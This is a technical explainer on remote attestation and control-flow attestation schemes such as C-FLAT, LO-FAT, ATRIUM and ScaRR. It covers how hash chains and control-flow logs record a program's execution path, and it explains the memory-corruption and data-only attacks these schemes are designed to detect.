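# Attesting how a program ran: control-flow and runtime-state attestation

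## What does a hash of the code leave unproved?

Control-flow attestation produces signed evidence of which branches and function calls a program took, and in what order. Security researchers have developed it since about 2016, mostly for small embedded controllers, and have recently tried to adapt it to cloud servers and graphics processors. It extends remote attestation, an older procedure in which one machine proves to another which software it has loaded. The newer technique addresses the problem that a machine can load exactly the right software and still run it in a way its programmers never intended.

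### A challenge and a signed reply

In remote attestation, a party called the verifier wants to know the state of a device called the prover. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives some reasons. A bank's back end might refuse to transact with a system that is not in a known good state. A manufacturer might release a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to devices that prove they have a suitable protected environment. The RFC calls the prover an "attester" and whoever acts on the verifier's judgement (the bank or the manufacturer) a "relying party".

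The evidence begins with a measurement, which in this field usually means a cryptographic hash: a short number of fixed length, computed from a file in such a way that any change to the file yields a different number. Abera, Asokan and colleagues, in *Things, Trouble, Trust*, a 2016 survey of attestation for small connected devices, describe how a PC measures itself with the help of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a co-processor that guards keys and records software state. At power-on the firmware hashes the next program in the boot chain, that program hashes its successor, and so on upwards. Each hash goes into a log and also into a register on the TPM. Software cannot overwrite this register. It can only extend it, which means that the TPM hashes the old contents together with the new measurement and keeps the result:

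new value = H(old value, measurement)

A malicious program that starts late in the chain therefore cannot erase the trace of an earlier one.

To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a key certified as belonging to a genuine TPM. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the chain from the log, and compares the hashes with a list of values it already regards as good.

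The nonce stops a compromised device from replaying a reply it recorded before it was compromised, but it shows only that the signature is recent. As Birkholz and colleagues note, a device may have collected the signed values long before it signed them, for instance at boot, and its state may change immediately afterward. A server that booted in March can return a fresh, correctly signed reply in October with hashes that still describe the server as it was in March.

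Attestation depends on a root of trust, the part of the prover that the attacker is assumed unable to alter. In *SoK*, a systematic review of runtime defences, Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) divide the root of trust's functions into measuring the software, storing the secret keys and signing the report. A TPM can act as the root of trust, as can protected processor modes such as ARM's TrustZone and Intel's SGX. A vulnerability in the root of trust can compromise the whole system, so designers try to keep it small.

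Verifiers have to maintain long lists of good hashes, because any upgrade or configuration change produces a new hash, even on a machine that remains trustworthy. Intel's SGX shortens these lists by measuring only the software inside an enclave, an isolated region of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. But *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) describes the measurement in such systems as a snapshot of the enclave after initialisation, which gives no protection against an attacker who later exploits a bug in the enclave's software.

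### A small program and its graph

Most of these attacks start from a memory error. C and C++, still the usual languages for low-level software, let a program copy 300 bytes of input into a space meant for 200. The extra 100 bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory. That may be an ordinary variable or a return address, which the processor stores when one function calls another so that it can resume the caller at the right place. Other bugs let an attacker write to almost any location.

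*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first scheme for control-flow attestation. It illustrates the problem using a program that runs either a privileged or an ordinary routine, depending on a variable called `auth`. The version below adds an input buffer and a pointer so that a single bug enables every attack that follows.

```
read:    copy the incoming request into a 200-byte buffer
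         (no check on its length)
check:   if auth is true, go to admin; otherwise go to user
admin:   open an administrator's session
user:    send back the text that reply points to
```

Here `auth` holds the result of an earlier password test, and `reply` holds the memory address of a harmless greeting.

A control-flow graph maps such a program. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a jump that the program permits from one block to another. This program has four nodes and three edges (`read` to `check`, `check` to `admin`, and `check` to `user`), so it has two legitimate paths, one for administrators and one for everybody else. Real graphs are larger. The controller of an open-source syringe pump, which Abera and colleagues used to test their scheme, has about 13,000 instructions and 332 edges, 20 of them loops.

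A hash of the code covers jumps whose destinations are written into the code. For other jumps, such as function returns and calls through a stored function address, the processor reads the destination from memory when it jumps. A hash taken at load time cannot cover these destinations because they do not exist yet.

### Four attacks on the same program

**Code injection.** The attacker sends a request that contains machine instructions and is long enough to overwrite the return address of `read` with the address of the buffer. When `read` finishes, the processor jumps into the request and executes it, entering a node that is not in the graph. The load-time hash stays the same because the root of trust took it before the request arrived. Hashing the program's code again would not help, since the new instructions sit in data memory. Rehashing would help if the attacker had overwritten the program's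 own instructions in place. Ammar and colleagues regard such repeated measurement as essential for highly privileged software and for simple microcontrollers, where a complete ban on modifying code would also rule out remote updates.

An attacker can also hijack a jump by overwriting the return address with the address of `admin`. The processor then goes from `read` straight to `admin` and skips the test. The graph has no edge from `read` to `admin`, but every instruction that runs is the program's own, so the hash would be the same even if the root of trust took it again during the attack.

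The general form of this attack is return-oriented programming. The attacker finds short runs of instructions in the program that end in a return, called "gadgets", and writes a series of false return addresses into memory so that each gadget leads to the next. Jump-oriented programming does the same with fragments that end in an indirect jump or call. Abera and colleagues built such a chain for the syringe pump. It loaded a value into the register that carries a function's argument, then transferred control to the routine that moves the syringe, so the pump dispensed unrequested liquid. Because they had planted the memory bug themselves, their experiment is evidence that a program of modest size contains enough usable fragments, but it is little guide to how easily an outsider could have broken into that pump.

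An attacker can leave the return address alone and change the flag `auth` from false to true. Execution then goes from `read` to `check` to `admin`, the same path it takes for a real administrator, so every jump is legal even though the user is not an administrator. The hash does not change, because it covers only the code and `auth` is data. Even if the measurement included `auth`, the verifier could not list a single good value for it, because the correct value differs from run to run.

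Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, carried out this attack on a real server for SSH, the protocol for remote logins. The server kept a flag named `authenticated` and stayed in a loop, reading packets and testing passwords, until the flag became true. A routine that inspected every incoming packet copied the packet's size from a 32-bit number into a 16-bit one. With a large enough packet, the copy came out as zero, and this error let the sender write to a memory location of their choosing. While the server was waiting for the root password, Chen and colleagues sent a packet that used this error to set the flag. The server then correctly rejected the password but did not reset the flag, so the loop ended and the server opened a root shell. Their program did not yet compute a valid checksum for the packet, so they switched off the server's checksum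 test for the demonstration. They pointed to a publicly available attack that already did the calculation, so the shortcut does little to weaken the result.

If no administrator has logged in, a run through `admin` is suspicious even if all its jumps are legal. A verifier can detect this only if it has both the path the run took, which the code hash doesn't reveal, and login information from outside the program.

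Finally, the attacker corrupts a pointer, overwriting `reply` with the address of a private key. Execution goes from `read` to `check` to `user`, as it should for an ordinary visitor, and the program sends the key over the network. The hash and the path are both unchanged. Only the value of one variable differs, and a program changes its variables all the time. Abera and colleagues describe this case and say that C-FLAT can't detect it.

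Chen and colleagues give a real example that comes very close to this. WU-FTPD, a widely used file-transfer server, gave up its root privileges after a user logged in. For one network operation it briefly took them back, then switched back to the user's ID, which it read from a stored copy. Chen and colleagues overwrote that copy with zero, the root user's ID. The server made the same calls in the same order but kept its root privileges. The attacker could then download the system's password file, add an entry and upload it again.

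The corrupted flag and the corrupted pointer are both data-only attacks, which *SoK* defines as attacks that make no jump outside the graph. (Chen and colleagues call them "non-control-data" attacks, and the survey *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks* uses the term "data-oriented".) Before 2005 most researchers thought such attacks were rare in practice. Chen and colleagues succeeded against FTP, SSH, Telnet and web servers, each time gaining the same privileges as a conventional exploit of the same bug. They had to read the source code by hand to find variables worth corrupting, whereas a return address is a target in almost any program. They thought the attacks were rare because attackers had easier options, and expected attackers to turn to data once defences closed those options off. Later researchers chained data corruptions into arbitrary computation, a technique called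 data-oriented programming.

### Why write-xor-execute stops only injected code

Operating systems have a well-established defence against injected code, called write-xor-execute or data execution prevention. They mark each page of memory as writable or executable, but never both. The injection then fails because the request buffer has to be writable, so the processor will not run anything in it. The attacker cannot overwrite the program's own instructions either, because they are in executable pages.

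The other attacks need no new instructions. A hijacked jump lands on a page that is already executable, and the flag and the pointer are on pages that must stay writable for the program to work. Chen and colleagues made this point about the non-executable memory that Windows XP and Linux had recently introduced, and added that attackers could bypass it by returning into existing library code.

The rule's protection against injected code depends on who enforces it. Ammar and colleagues observe that privileged software, such as an operating system's kernel, can usually switch the rule off. Some ordinary programs also have legitimate reasons to change the permissions on their own code pages, and an attacker who corrupts the arguments of the request to do so can make a page writable and then write code into it. Abera and colleagues concede that a record of the program's path would not directly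 reveal this, although an unexpected call by the injected code might later expose it.

Graphics processors are an exception to the 2016 statement by Abera and colleagues that all modern platforms had hardware support for the rule. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory on NVIDIA GPUs has no execute-permission bit, so the GPU can run an ordinary writable allocation as code. The paper also found that existing GPU attestation checked a program only when it was loaded. Its own scheme relies on another defence against injected code.

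### What a runtime scheme might prove

*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) defines runtime attestation as remotely verifying properties beyond the presence of correct code in the prover's memory. Three such properties recur in the research.

A hash of the code does not prove which path the program took when it ran. To prove that, the root of trust records the jumps as they happen and signs the record, which C-FLAT stores as a running hash. A verifier can then detect injected code and hijacked jumps, because both take the program off its control-flow graph. A verifier who knows which path the program should have taken can also detect a corrupted flag that sent it down a different one. Control-flow integrity, a defence that blocks illegal jumps on the device itself, does not stop this last attack, because the jumps are all legal.

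A hash of the code also leaves the program's data unproved. To detect the corrupted pointer, the verifier needs evidence about values, such as what input the program received or which instruction last wrote to a variable before another instruction read it. Recording all of this would add far more overhead than recording jumps, so a scheme has to choose which variables to track.

Finally, a hash of the code does not prove that a function ran at all. A sensor may hold the correct measuring routine, pass every hash check, and send a made-up temperature without ever calling the routine. A proof of execution shows that a particular output came from a complete, undisturbed run of a particular function. It can also be extended to record the path a program took. Tiny-CFA, a scheme for very small microcontrollers, records a program's jumps on top of an existing proof-of-execution design called APEX.

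## How does a hash chain record the path a program took?

C-FLAT (Abera et al., 2016) extends a hash the way a TPM does, but with the blocks of a running program instead of boot measurements. Each time the program leaves a block, the root of trust hashes the block's identifier together with the previous hash. At the end of the run, the root of trust signs the last hash, which is short but depends on every block the program went through and on their order.

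Abera and colleagues considered recording every instruction, or at least every jump, and rejected both. Either record grows as the program runs, so a small device would have trouble storing it, and the verifier would have to process all of it afterwards. With a hash chain, the device can discard each jump right after hashing it.

### From the graph to a signed report

Once for each program, before any device is deployed, the verifier derives the control-flow graph from the binary, computes the hash of each path through the graph, and stores the hashes in a database. The device never needs the graph, which would not fit in its memory. Abera and colleagues acknowledge that exploring all the paths of an arbitrary program is an open problem, and they limit the method to small embedded programs. For their prototype, they ran the program on a set of inputs and recorded the resulting hashes instead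 of computing them from the binary. If those inputs miss a legitimate path, its hash is not in the database and the verifier will treat that path as an attack.

To attest a run, the verifier sends a challenge c, which contains a nonce and the name of the program or function to run. The device executes it, and an isolated component, the measurement engine, computes the chain:

```
H_i = H(H_prev, N_i)      with H_prev = 0 for the first block
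```

N_i identifies the block that the program is leaving, and H is BLAKE2, a fast cryptographic hash function. Abera and colleagues call the final result Auth. The engine then returns a report:

```
r = Sig_K(Auth, c)
```

The engine signs Auth and the challenge with a key K that only it holds. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce and looks up Auth in its database.

The two legitimate paths through the login program from the previous section have chains that share the first two steps:

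```
H1 = H(0,  read)
H2 = H(H1, check)

H3 = H(H2, admin)     an administrator's run: read, check, admin
H4 = H(H2, user)      everybody else's run:   read, check, user
```

The database therefore holds H3 and H4. An attacker who overwrites the return address of `read` to skip the test and land in `admin` produces H(H1, admin), which is not in the database. Injected code adds a block X that is not in the graph, and the chain continues from H(H1, X), which is also not in the database. An attacker who corrupts the `auth` flag produces H3, the hash of a real administrator's run, and one who corrupts the `reply` pointer produces H4, the hash of an honest visitor's run.

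C-FLAT identifies a block by the addresses of its entry and exit, so a jump into the middle of a legitimate block also changes the hash. This method fails if the operating system loads the program at a random address each time, a common defence on larger machines. Abera and colleagues accepted this limitation because many embedded devices do not randomise addresses, and they suggest reporting the program's starting address for devices that do.

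Sha, Shepherd and colleagues (2024) surveyed 31 schemes in *Control-Flow Attestation* and found that much of the later work uses the same recurrence with a different item in place of N_i. Some schemes hash the source and destination of each jump, and others hash the entry and exit points of each block. Most use a sound hash function, but two, ARCADIS and LAPE, have used MD5, for which cryptographers can construct two inputs with the same hash. This doesn't establish that an attacker could steer a real program along two paths with the same hash, but the chain is useful only if different paths give different results.

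Sha and colleagues also describe a drawback of any good hash function. The function can't be reversed, and one extra jump changes the result completely, so a verifier that receives an unknown hash can detect that something went wrong but not where in the program it happened. This makes the underlying bug harder to find and repair. Many later schemes send a full log of jumps instead, partly for this reason.

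### How each jump reaches the measurement engine

C-FLAT has to modify a program to make it report its jumps. Abera and colleagues built their prototype on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap single-board computer whose Arm processor includes TrustZone. TrustZone divides the processor into a Normal World, for ordinary software, and a Secure World, whose memory the Normal World cannot access. The attested program runs in the Normal World without an operating system, and the measurement engine runs in the Secure World.

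Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program's binary. It overwrites each branch, call and return with an instruction that leads to a trampoline, a short routine that makes a detour through the engine. One trampoline serves all instructions of the same type. When the program reaches a rewritten instruction, the following happens:

1. The detour leaves its own return address in the link register, where Arm processors keep return addresses, and from this the trampoline identifies the original instruction.
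2. The trampoline finds the original destination. For a direct branch it reads a table that the tool prepared. For an indirect branch it reads the register that holds the destination, and for a function return it reads the saved return address.
3. The trampoline switches the processor to the Secure World and passes on the source and destination. The engine extends the chain.
4. The processor switches back, and the trampoline jumps to the original destination.

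A conditional branch that the program does not take never reaches the trampoline. The engine infers the untaken branch afterwards from the table, using the start of the last block and the place where the program next jumped.

The trampolines sit in the Normal World, where an attacker can reach them, so C-FLAT still needs static attestation, an ordinary hash of the code, to show that nobody has altered them. An attacker might also hijack a trampoline as it runs and feed false addresses to the engine. Abera and colleagues say the engine can detect this by comparing the destination it received with the real one before it returns control.

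Abera and colleagues present C-FLAT as a scheme that needs no source code. However, its binary rewriting works only if the program reserves the link register for return addresses, which they propose to enforce with a compiler option. Anyone whose binary breaks this rule would have to recompile it from source.

If a device pauses the program to handle an interrupt, the handler's blocks enter any chain of this kind and produce a hash that the verifier does not expect. Sha and colleagues describe a later scheme, ISC-FLAT, that traps interrupts inside the protected environment and records in the report where each one occurred.

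### Loops as sub-programs

Loops are harder to handle than straight code. Abera and colleagues use an example with this shape:

```
N1: work before the loop
N2: while condition 1 holds
N3:     test condition 2
N4:         if it holds, do one thing
N5:         otherwise, do another
N6:     end of the body, go back to N2
N7: work after the loop
```

A plain chain would include every pass through a loop. If the loop runs ten times and each pass goes through either N4 or N5, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences, each with its own hash. The verifier would need more hashes for every other possible number of passes, and each further loop in the program would multiply the total.

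C-FLAT treats the loop as a small program of its own. When execution reaches N2, the engine saves the current hash, H1, and starts a new chain from zero for each pass:

```
HA = H(H(H(H(0, N2), N3), N4), N6)      a pass through N4
HB = H(H(H(H(0, N2), N3), N5), N6)      a pass through N5
```

The engine keeps a counter for each distinct result. After seven passes through N4 and three through N5, the report contains the pairs (HA, 7) and (HB, 3). The main chain then resumes from the saved value, as H(H1, N2) followed by N7, so its value is the same whether the loop ran ten times or not at all. The verifier needs only to store HA and HB and decide which counts are plausible, but the report grows with every distinct path through a loop body.

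A program may enter the same loop at several points in a run, and the verifier has to tell these apart. C-FLAT therefore attaches the hash from just before the loop began, H1 in this example, to each set of counts. An inner loop or a recursive call starts another chain and gets its own entries.

A `break` statement leaves a loop from the middle of its body, so the program doesn't return to N2, where the engine would normally complete the pass and count it. If N5 contains a `break`, the engine records in the main chain that the loop began after H1 and ended at N5. It does the same for a `goto` that leaves one or more loops.

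The engine also has to detect when a loop has ended. It treats the loop as finished when execution reaches or passes a block that lies after the loop in memory. But the loop body may call a function located later in memory, and the engine would then wrongly treat this call as the end of the loop. To prevent this, C-FLAT tracks calls and returns, and does not test for the end of the loop until the function returns.

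### What the counts leave out

The pairs record how often each path occurred but not in what order. Suppose a device processes one command in each pass of a loop, either login, logout or opening a valve. In one run, an operator logs in, opens the valve twice and logs out. In another, the operator logs in, opens the valve once and logs out, and an attacker then corrupts the flag that marks the session as open and opens the valve again. Both runs contain one login, two valve openings and one logout, all by legitimate paths, so their hashes and counts are identical. A plain chain over the whole run would have produced a different hash for each.

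This weakens one of Abera and colleagues' claims. They write that C-FLAT captures the order of calls in counterfeit object-oriented programming, an attack that abuses a loop in a C++ program to call a series of existing methods. By their own description of the counters, C-FLAT captures that order only within a single pass of the loop. If the loop calls one method per pass, the report shows only which methods ran and how often. The verifier may still notice the attack if it calls a method that doesn't belong in the loop, because that adds an unknown hash. It would not notice a new ordering of methods that do belong there.

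Some later schemes deliberately ignore the order of jumps. Sha and colleagues cite DIAT, a scheme for drones whose hash depends only on which jumps occurred and how often, so the verifier has far fewer values to store. They warn that an attacker might find a malicious sequence with the same hash as a legitimate one, and they list this as an open research challenge.

### Matching returns to calls

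Suppose blocks A and B both call a function F, which should return to A' when called from A and to B' when called from B. The control-flow graph has edges from F to both A' and B', because both returns happen in honest runs. An attacker who overwrites the return address can therefore make the program go from A to F to B' while following only edges in the graph. Abera and colleagues note that attackers can build various attacks from such mismatched returns.

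The chain can distinguish the cases because it still depends on A when the program leaves F. The verifier only has to leave the mismatched path off its list of legitimate paths. To do this, it gives each call and its proper return the same index when it analyses the program, and stores hashes only for paths on which the indices match.

This is straightforward when the call specifies its function directly. If the program calls a function through an address in memory, the analysis may fail to work out which functions the address can point to. Abera and colleagues suggest running the program to see which functions it actually calls, or allowing every return to go to the instruction after any unresolved call. The second option accepts some paths that no uncompromised run would take.

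### The syringe pump and the soldering iron

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the syringe pump from the previous section. The original controller runs on an Arduino, a microcontroller board without TrustZone, so they ported it to the Raspberry Pi. The port changed less than a quarter of the source code. The program accepts two kinds of command over a serial line, one to set a quantity of fluid and one to move the syringe. They attested only the code that runs right after a command arrives.

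The longest report for setting a quantity was 1,527 bytes and covered 18 distinct loop paths, while the longest for moving the syringe was 1,179 bytes and covered 14. That is about 85 bytes per loop path, so the loops account for nearly all of the report's size. Each type of command always gave the same final hash, whatever the quantity, because the quantity changes only how many times a particular loop runs.

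The added time rose in a straight line with the number of jumps. Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed 0.5 ml, 2.4 seconds for 1.0 ml and 4.8 seconds for 2.0 ml. (The timing runs covered quantities from 1 to 1,000 microlitres, so the 2.0 ml figure is presumably an extrapolation.)

Abera and colleagues report an overhead of 0.03% to 0.13%, which is the added time as a share of the time a medical pump takes to deliver the fluid. At 0.5 ml per hour, a dose of 0.5 ml takes an hour, so the 1.2 seconds that C-FLAT adds is 0.03% of the delivery time. The percentages are fair for a slow infusion, but they don't measure how much C-FLAT slows the processor. If a pump had to deliver that dose in ten seconds, the same 1.2 seconds would add 12%.

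Most of the overhead came from the measurement algorithm in the Secure World, which took 79.8% of the added time when setting a quantity and 72.3% when moving the syringe. Switching between the two worlds took 11.9% and 17.5%, and the trampolines took the rest. When nobody requests attestation, the overhead falls by 72% to 80%, which is about the algorithm's share, but the rewritten program still incurs the remainder.

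Switching between worlds takes about 3,700 cycles on one Arm processor that Abera and colleagues cite, and they expect a newer version of TrustZone for microcontrollers to reduce this to a few cycles. By their figures, even eliminating the switching time would reduce the overhead by less than a fifth.

Abera and colleagues also attested the temperature controller of a soldering iron, a larger program with 70,000 instructions and 1,020 edges, 40 of them loops. Its critical control loop reads the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the heating. C-FLAT added an average of 237 microseconds to each iteration over 100 runs, and the reports were at most 490 bytes. If the device attests one iteration per second, attestation takes about 0.02% of the time (they report 0.03%). A motor controller that ran a similar loop a thousand times a second would spend nearly a quarter of its time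 on attestation.

The added time can also disrupt a program directly. Some embedded programs wait by running an empty loop a fixed number of times, and the detours lengthen that wait. Abera and colleagues recommend using the hardware's timers instead.

### Three exploits against the pump

Abera and colleagues wrote three exploits for the pump to test whether C-FLAT detects attacks. One, the return-oriented chain that dispenses liquid without a request, produced a hash that was not among the verifier's known hashes.

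Another exploit corrupted the variable that holds the dose, so the pump dispensed the wrong amount. Every jump was legal and the hash was normal, but the loop that drives the syringe ran the wrong number of times, and the report included that count. The verifier could detect this because it knew the requested dose and this pump controls the dose by repeating a loop. If the program had stored the dose as the length of a single delay, the same corruption would have changed neither the hash nor the count.

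The remaining exploit attacked the keypad. Each key produces a voltage, and the program searches a table of voltage ranges to identify the key. Abera and colleagues altered the ranges so that the program behaved as though someone had pressed the key that moves the syringe. The search loop stops at the matching entry, so its iteration count shows which key the program registered. To detect the attack, the verifier still has to know from another source that nobody touched the keypad.

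The verifier could detect only the return-oriented chain from the database of legitimate hashes. To detect the corrupted quantity and the altered keypad table, it also needed to know what should have happened. This is realistic for a pump that a hospital controls remotely, but less so for a device that reacts to its surroundings.

### Recording in hardware: LO-FAT

In *LO-FAT*, Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues (2017) moved the recording and hashing into circuits attached to the processor core. Several of them had worked on C-FLAT, and they wanted to remove its overhead and its dependence on rewritten binaries. If the rewriting tool misses a branch, an attacker may be able to use that branch without it being recorded.

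LO-FAT adds its circuits to Pulpino, an open-source 32-bit microcontroller. On every clock cycle, a branch filter reads the current instruction and its address from the core and picks out branches, jumps and returns. For each one, it outputs the source and destination addresses as a pair. Outside loops, the pair goes straight to a hash engine that computes SHA-3, a standard hash function. After absorbing nine pairs, the engine cannot accept input for three cycles, so a small buffer holds any pairs that arrive in the meantime and the core never has to wait.

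LO-FAT runs unmodified programs, whose code doesn't mark where loops begin, so the hardware identifies loops with a heuristic based on how compilers work. A jump to an earlier address is usually either a loop starting its next pass or a call to a function that sits earlier in memory. Calls store a return address in the link register and loops do not, so LO-FAT treats every backward jump that leaves the register unchanged as a loop. Dessouky and colleagues based this rule on the RISC-V manual and on compiler output they inspected. The rule could fail on hand-written code that ignores the convention.

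Inside a loop, a separate circuit labels each pass with a string of bits, using 1 for each jump the processor takes and 0 for each one it does not. In a loop like the earlier example, a pass through N5 has the code 011 because the program enters the body (0), jumps to N5 (1) and jumps back to the start (1). A pass through N4 has the code 0011 because the program enters the body (0), falls through into N4 (0), jumps over N5 (1) and jumps back to the start (1). The code is an index into a table of counters. If the counter is at zero, the path is new and the engine hashes its address pairs. Otherwise the circuit adds one to the counter and hashes nothing.

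The report lists the loop paths in the order they first occurred, which recovers a little of the ordering that the pairs alone lose. This would not help distinguish the two valve runs, because both have the same order (login, valve, logout) and the same totals.

Dessouky and colleagues simulated LO-FAT cycle by cycle on pieces of real embedded programs, including the syringe pump, and the attested software did not slow down. The design does need more chip area, adding about 20% to the logic of the Pulpino chip. They synthesised it for an FPGA (a reconfigurable chip for prototyping), where it also occupies 49 memory blocks of 36 kilobits each, nearly all for the loop counters.

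The table is this large because it has an eight-bit entry for every possible code. Dessouky and colleagues allowed codes of 16 bits, so a loop needs 8 × 2^16 bits, about half a megabit. They also allowed loops nested three deep, which brings the total to 1.5 megabits, or roughly 190 kilobytes. Most of the table stays empty, because real loops use few of the possible paths. Codes of 12 bits would need a sixteenth of the memory, but the hardware could then follow fewer branches in each pass. A jump through an address in memory uses four bits of the code, so even a 16-bit code can record at most four such jumps in a pass, and four would leave no room for ordinary branches.

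The hash engine is also expensive. Ammar and colleagues note that ACFA, a later hardware scheme, left it out to make the approach affordable for low-cost microcontrollers.

### ATRIUM and the attack on code memory

C-FLAT and LO-FAT both assume that nobody can change the program's code while it runs, because their chains record addresses, not instructions. If an attacker replaces the instructions inside a block and leaves the branches where they were, the chain stays the same.

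The ordinary code hash is supposed to rule this out, but it covers only the code present at the time of the check. An attacker can have good code in place during the check and run something else afterwards, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attack. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) attributes this weakness to earlier attestation methods in general.

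*ATRIUM* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker with physical access to the memory that holds the code, on or off the processor chip. Such an attacker could, for instance, supply the genuine program while the root of trust computes its hash and a malicious program when the processor fetches instructions. C-FLAT and LO-FAT both exclude physical attacks from their models. Zeitouni and colleagues carried out attacks of this kind on recently proposed attestation schemes, then designed ATRIUM to withstand them.

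According to Sha and colleagues, ATRIUM's hardware hashes instructions and their addresses at the execution stage of the processor's pipeline as the program runs. A malicious instruction has to pass through this stage to have any effect, so it ends up in the hash. ATRIUM therefore checks both the code and the path with a single measurement, which leaves an attacker no time to swap one program for another.

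ATRIUM also computes a separate hash for each loop. Sha and colleagues give the example of a program with five loops in a row, each running up to ten times. A single chain over the whole program can produce 100,000 (10^5) legitimate results. With separate hashes, the verifier stores ten values for each loop and one for the rest of the program, 51 in all.

Zeitouni and colleagues describe ATRIUM's added chip area and effect on performance as minimal, and Sha and colleagues report that it needs less on-chip memory than LO-FAT. Both designs add circuits inside the processor, so neither can protect a device already in use.

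## How can a verifier check a path when there are too many to list?

C-FLAT, LO-FAT and ATRIUM all treat loops separately, because each extra pass through a loop would otherwise produce a new legitimate hash. Ordinary branches multiply the hashes as well. A program with one two-way branch has two paths, and a second branch that doesn't depend on the first makes four. With n independent branches there are 2^n paths:

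| Branches | Paths | Storage at 32 bytes per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 33 kB |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 34 MB |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 GB |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 TB |

Researchers call this growth "path explosion". A verifier that checks a run by looking up its hash needs every legitimate hash in advance, and even a small program can have thirty branches. With loops, the number of paths has no upper limit. Sha and colleagues point out that the field's "paths" are what graph theorists call walks, because they can pass through the same block any number of times.

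The formula overstates the number of paths in real programs, whose branches often depend on each other. If a program tests the same unchanged flag twice, the second test always goes the same way as the first. A control-flow graph doesn't record such dependencies, so a verifier that works from the graph alone has to count the impossible combinations as legitimate. It could rule them out by reasoning about the values of variables, but that analysis is slow and is also subject to path explosion.

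### Searching for the path behind a hash

Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, consider how a verifier could check a hash without a list of legal paths. It would have to generate the paths from the graph one at a time, hash each, and stop when a result matches. At a billion paths per second, thirty branches would take about a second and sixty would take 36 years.

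An illegal path is harder to find because it isn't in the graph. A hijacked jump in the syringe pump's controller could land on any of about 13,000 instructions, so there are more than two trillion possible chains of three such jumps. Caulfield and colleagues say it is effectively impossible to learn from a hash how an attack worked.

A verifier that knew every input to the run could avoid the search by running the program itself on the same inputs and comparing the two hashes. But for a controller that reads sensors, the verifier usually has no independent copy of the readings.

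### Why the graph is only approximate

Even a verifier with unlimited storage would need an accurate control-flow graph to list the paths. Indirect jumps make such a graph hard to build, because an analyst has to work out in advance every destination each jump could have at run time. Ammar and colleagues describe this as an open problem for complex programs. Tools usually include too many destinations rather than too few. Some that work on binaries without source code allow an indirect call to reach any function whose address the program uses anywhere, and a return to go to any instruction that follows a call.

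Suppose a device chooses one of twenty command handlers through a table of addresses, and a maintenance menu elsewhere in the program stores the address of a factory-reset function. A permissive graph then has an edge from the command table's call to the factory-reset function. An attacker who overwrites an address in the command table with that function's address causes a jump that the graph permits.

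A graph with too few edges causes the opposite error, making the verifier mistake honest runs for attacks. The same happens in C-FLAT when the verifier's test runs miss a legitimate path.

### Sending the whole log

Many later schemes send a full log, called a control-flow log, that lists the destination of each jump in order, so the verifier has only one path to check. It starts at the program's first block and checks each logged jump against the edges that leave the current block. A path with thirty branches takes thirty checks, however many other paths the program has.

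For returns, the verifier keeps a shadow stack, its own copy of the return addresses the program should use. For each logged call, the verifier adds the address after the call to the stack. For each logged return, it removes the top address and compares it with the logged one. This detects the mismatched returns that C-FLAT had to exclude from its list of paths. For indirect calls, Caulfield and colleagues suggest that the verifier could emulate the program along the logged path to work out which destinations were valid at each call, which is more precise than using a graph made in advance.

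A log needs storage, though. If a program makes a million jumps per second and each entry takes four bytes, the log grows by 4 MB per second. Microcontrollers with Arm's Cortex-M processors have between 4 and 1,400 kB of data memory, so the log would fill even the largest memory in about a third of a second.

Designers therefore leave out what the verifier can reconstruct. The two possible destinations of a conditional branch are in the program's code, so a scheme called LiteHAX records such a branch as a single bit, 1 for taken and 0 for not taken. Many schemes also replace a repeated loop with one copy and a count, as C-FLAT did. OAT and ARI, two schemes for embedded devices, go further and hash the returns instead of logging them. Caulfield and colleagues compare the options on a run with a conditional branch, an indirect call and two returns:

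```
hash only:   one hash of e004, f000, e008 and a100
full log:    e004, f000, e008, a100
hybrid:      0, f000, and one hash of e008 and a100
```

With the hybrid record, the verifier can follow the branches and calls, use its shadow stack to work out where each return should have gone, and hash those addresses itself. If the two hashes differ, some return went to the wrong place, but the verifier can't tell which one. It also can't interpret the entries made after that return, since the program could have been anywhere by then.

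Researchers judge the hybrid record differently. Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) write in *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* that the rest of OAT's log lets it avoid the problems of the early hash-based schemes. Caulfield and colleagues consider hybrid records, like plain hashes, unsuitable for finding the cause of an attack. Both can be right, because the hybrid record avoids path explosion when the verifier decides whether a run was valid, but not when it tries to explain an invalid one.

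If the log still outgrows the memory, the device can send it in slices while the program runs. This saves memory, but the device has to spend time transmitting.

### Checkpoints in ScaRR

*ScaRR*, a 2019 scheme by Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, keeps the hashes but makes each one cover only a short stretch of the run. It is meant for large programs on servers, such as virtual machines in a cloud.

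ScaRR divides the program at checkpoints. These are the start and end of each thread, every point where the program calls the operating system or a library, and the conditions that control loops and recursion. Between two checkpoints the prover collects the calls, returns and branches that the program makes. At the second checkpoint it hashes the collection and stores a measurement with three parts:

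```
(checkpoint A, checkpoint B, H(jumps between A and B))
```

If a program has thirty independent branches and a checkpoint after every ten, the verifier needs 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 hashes instead of about a billion. The saving depends on where the checkpoints fall, so a stretch of thirty branches with no loop, system call or library call would still have about a billion paths.

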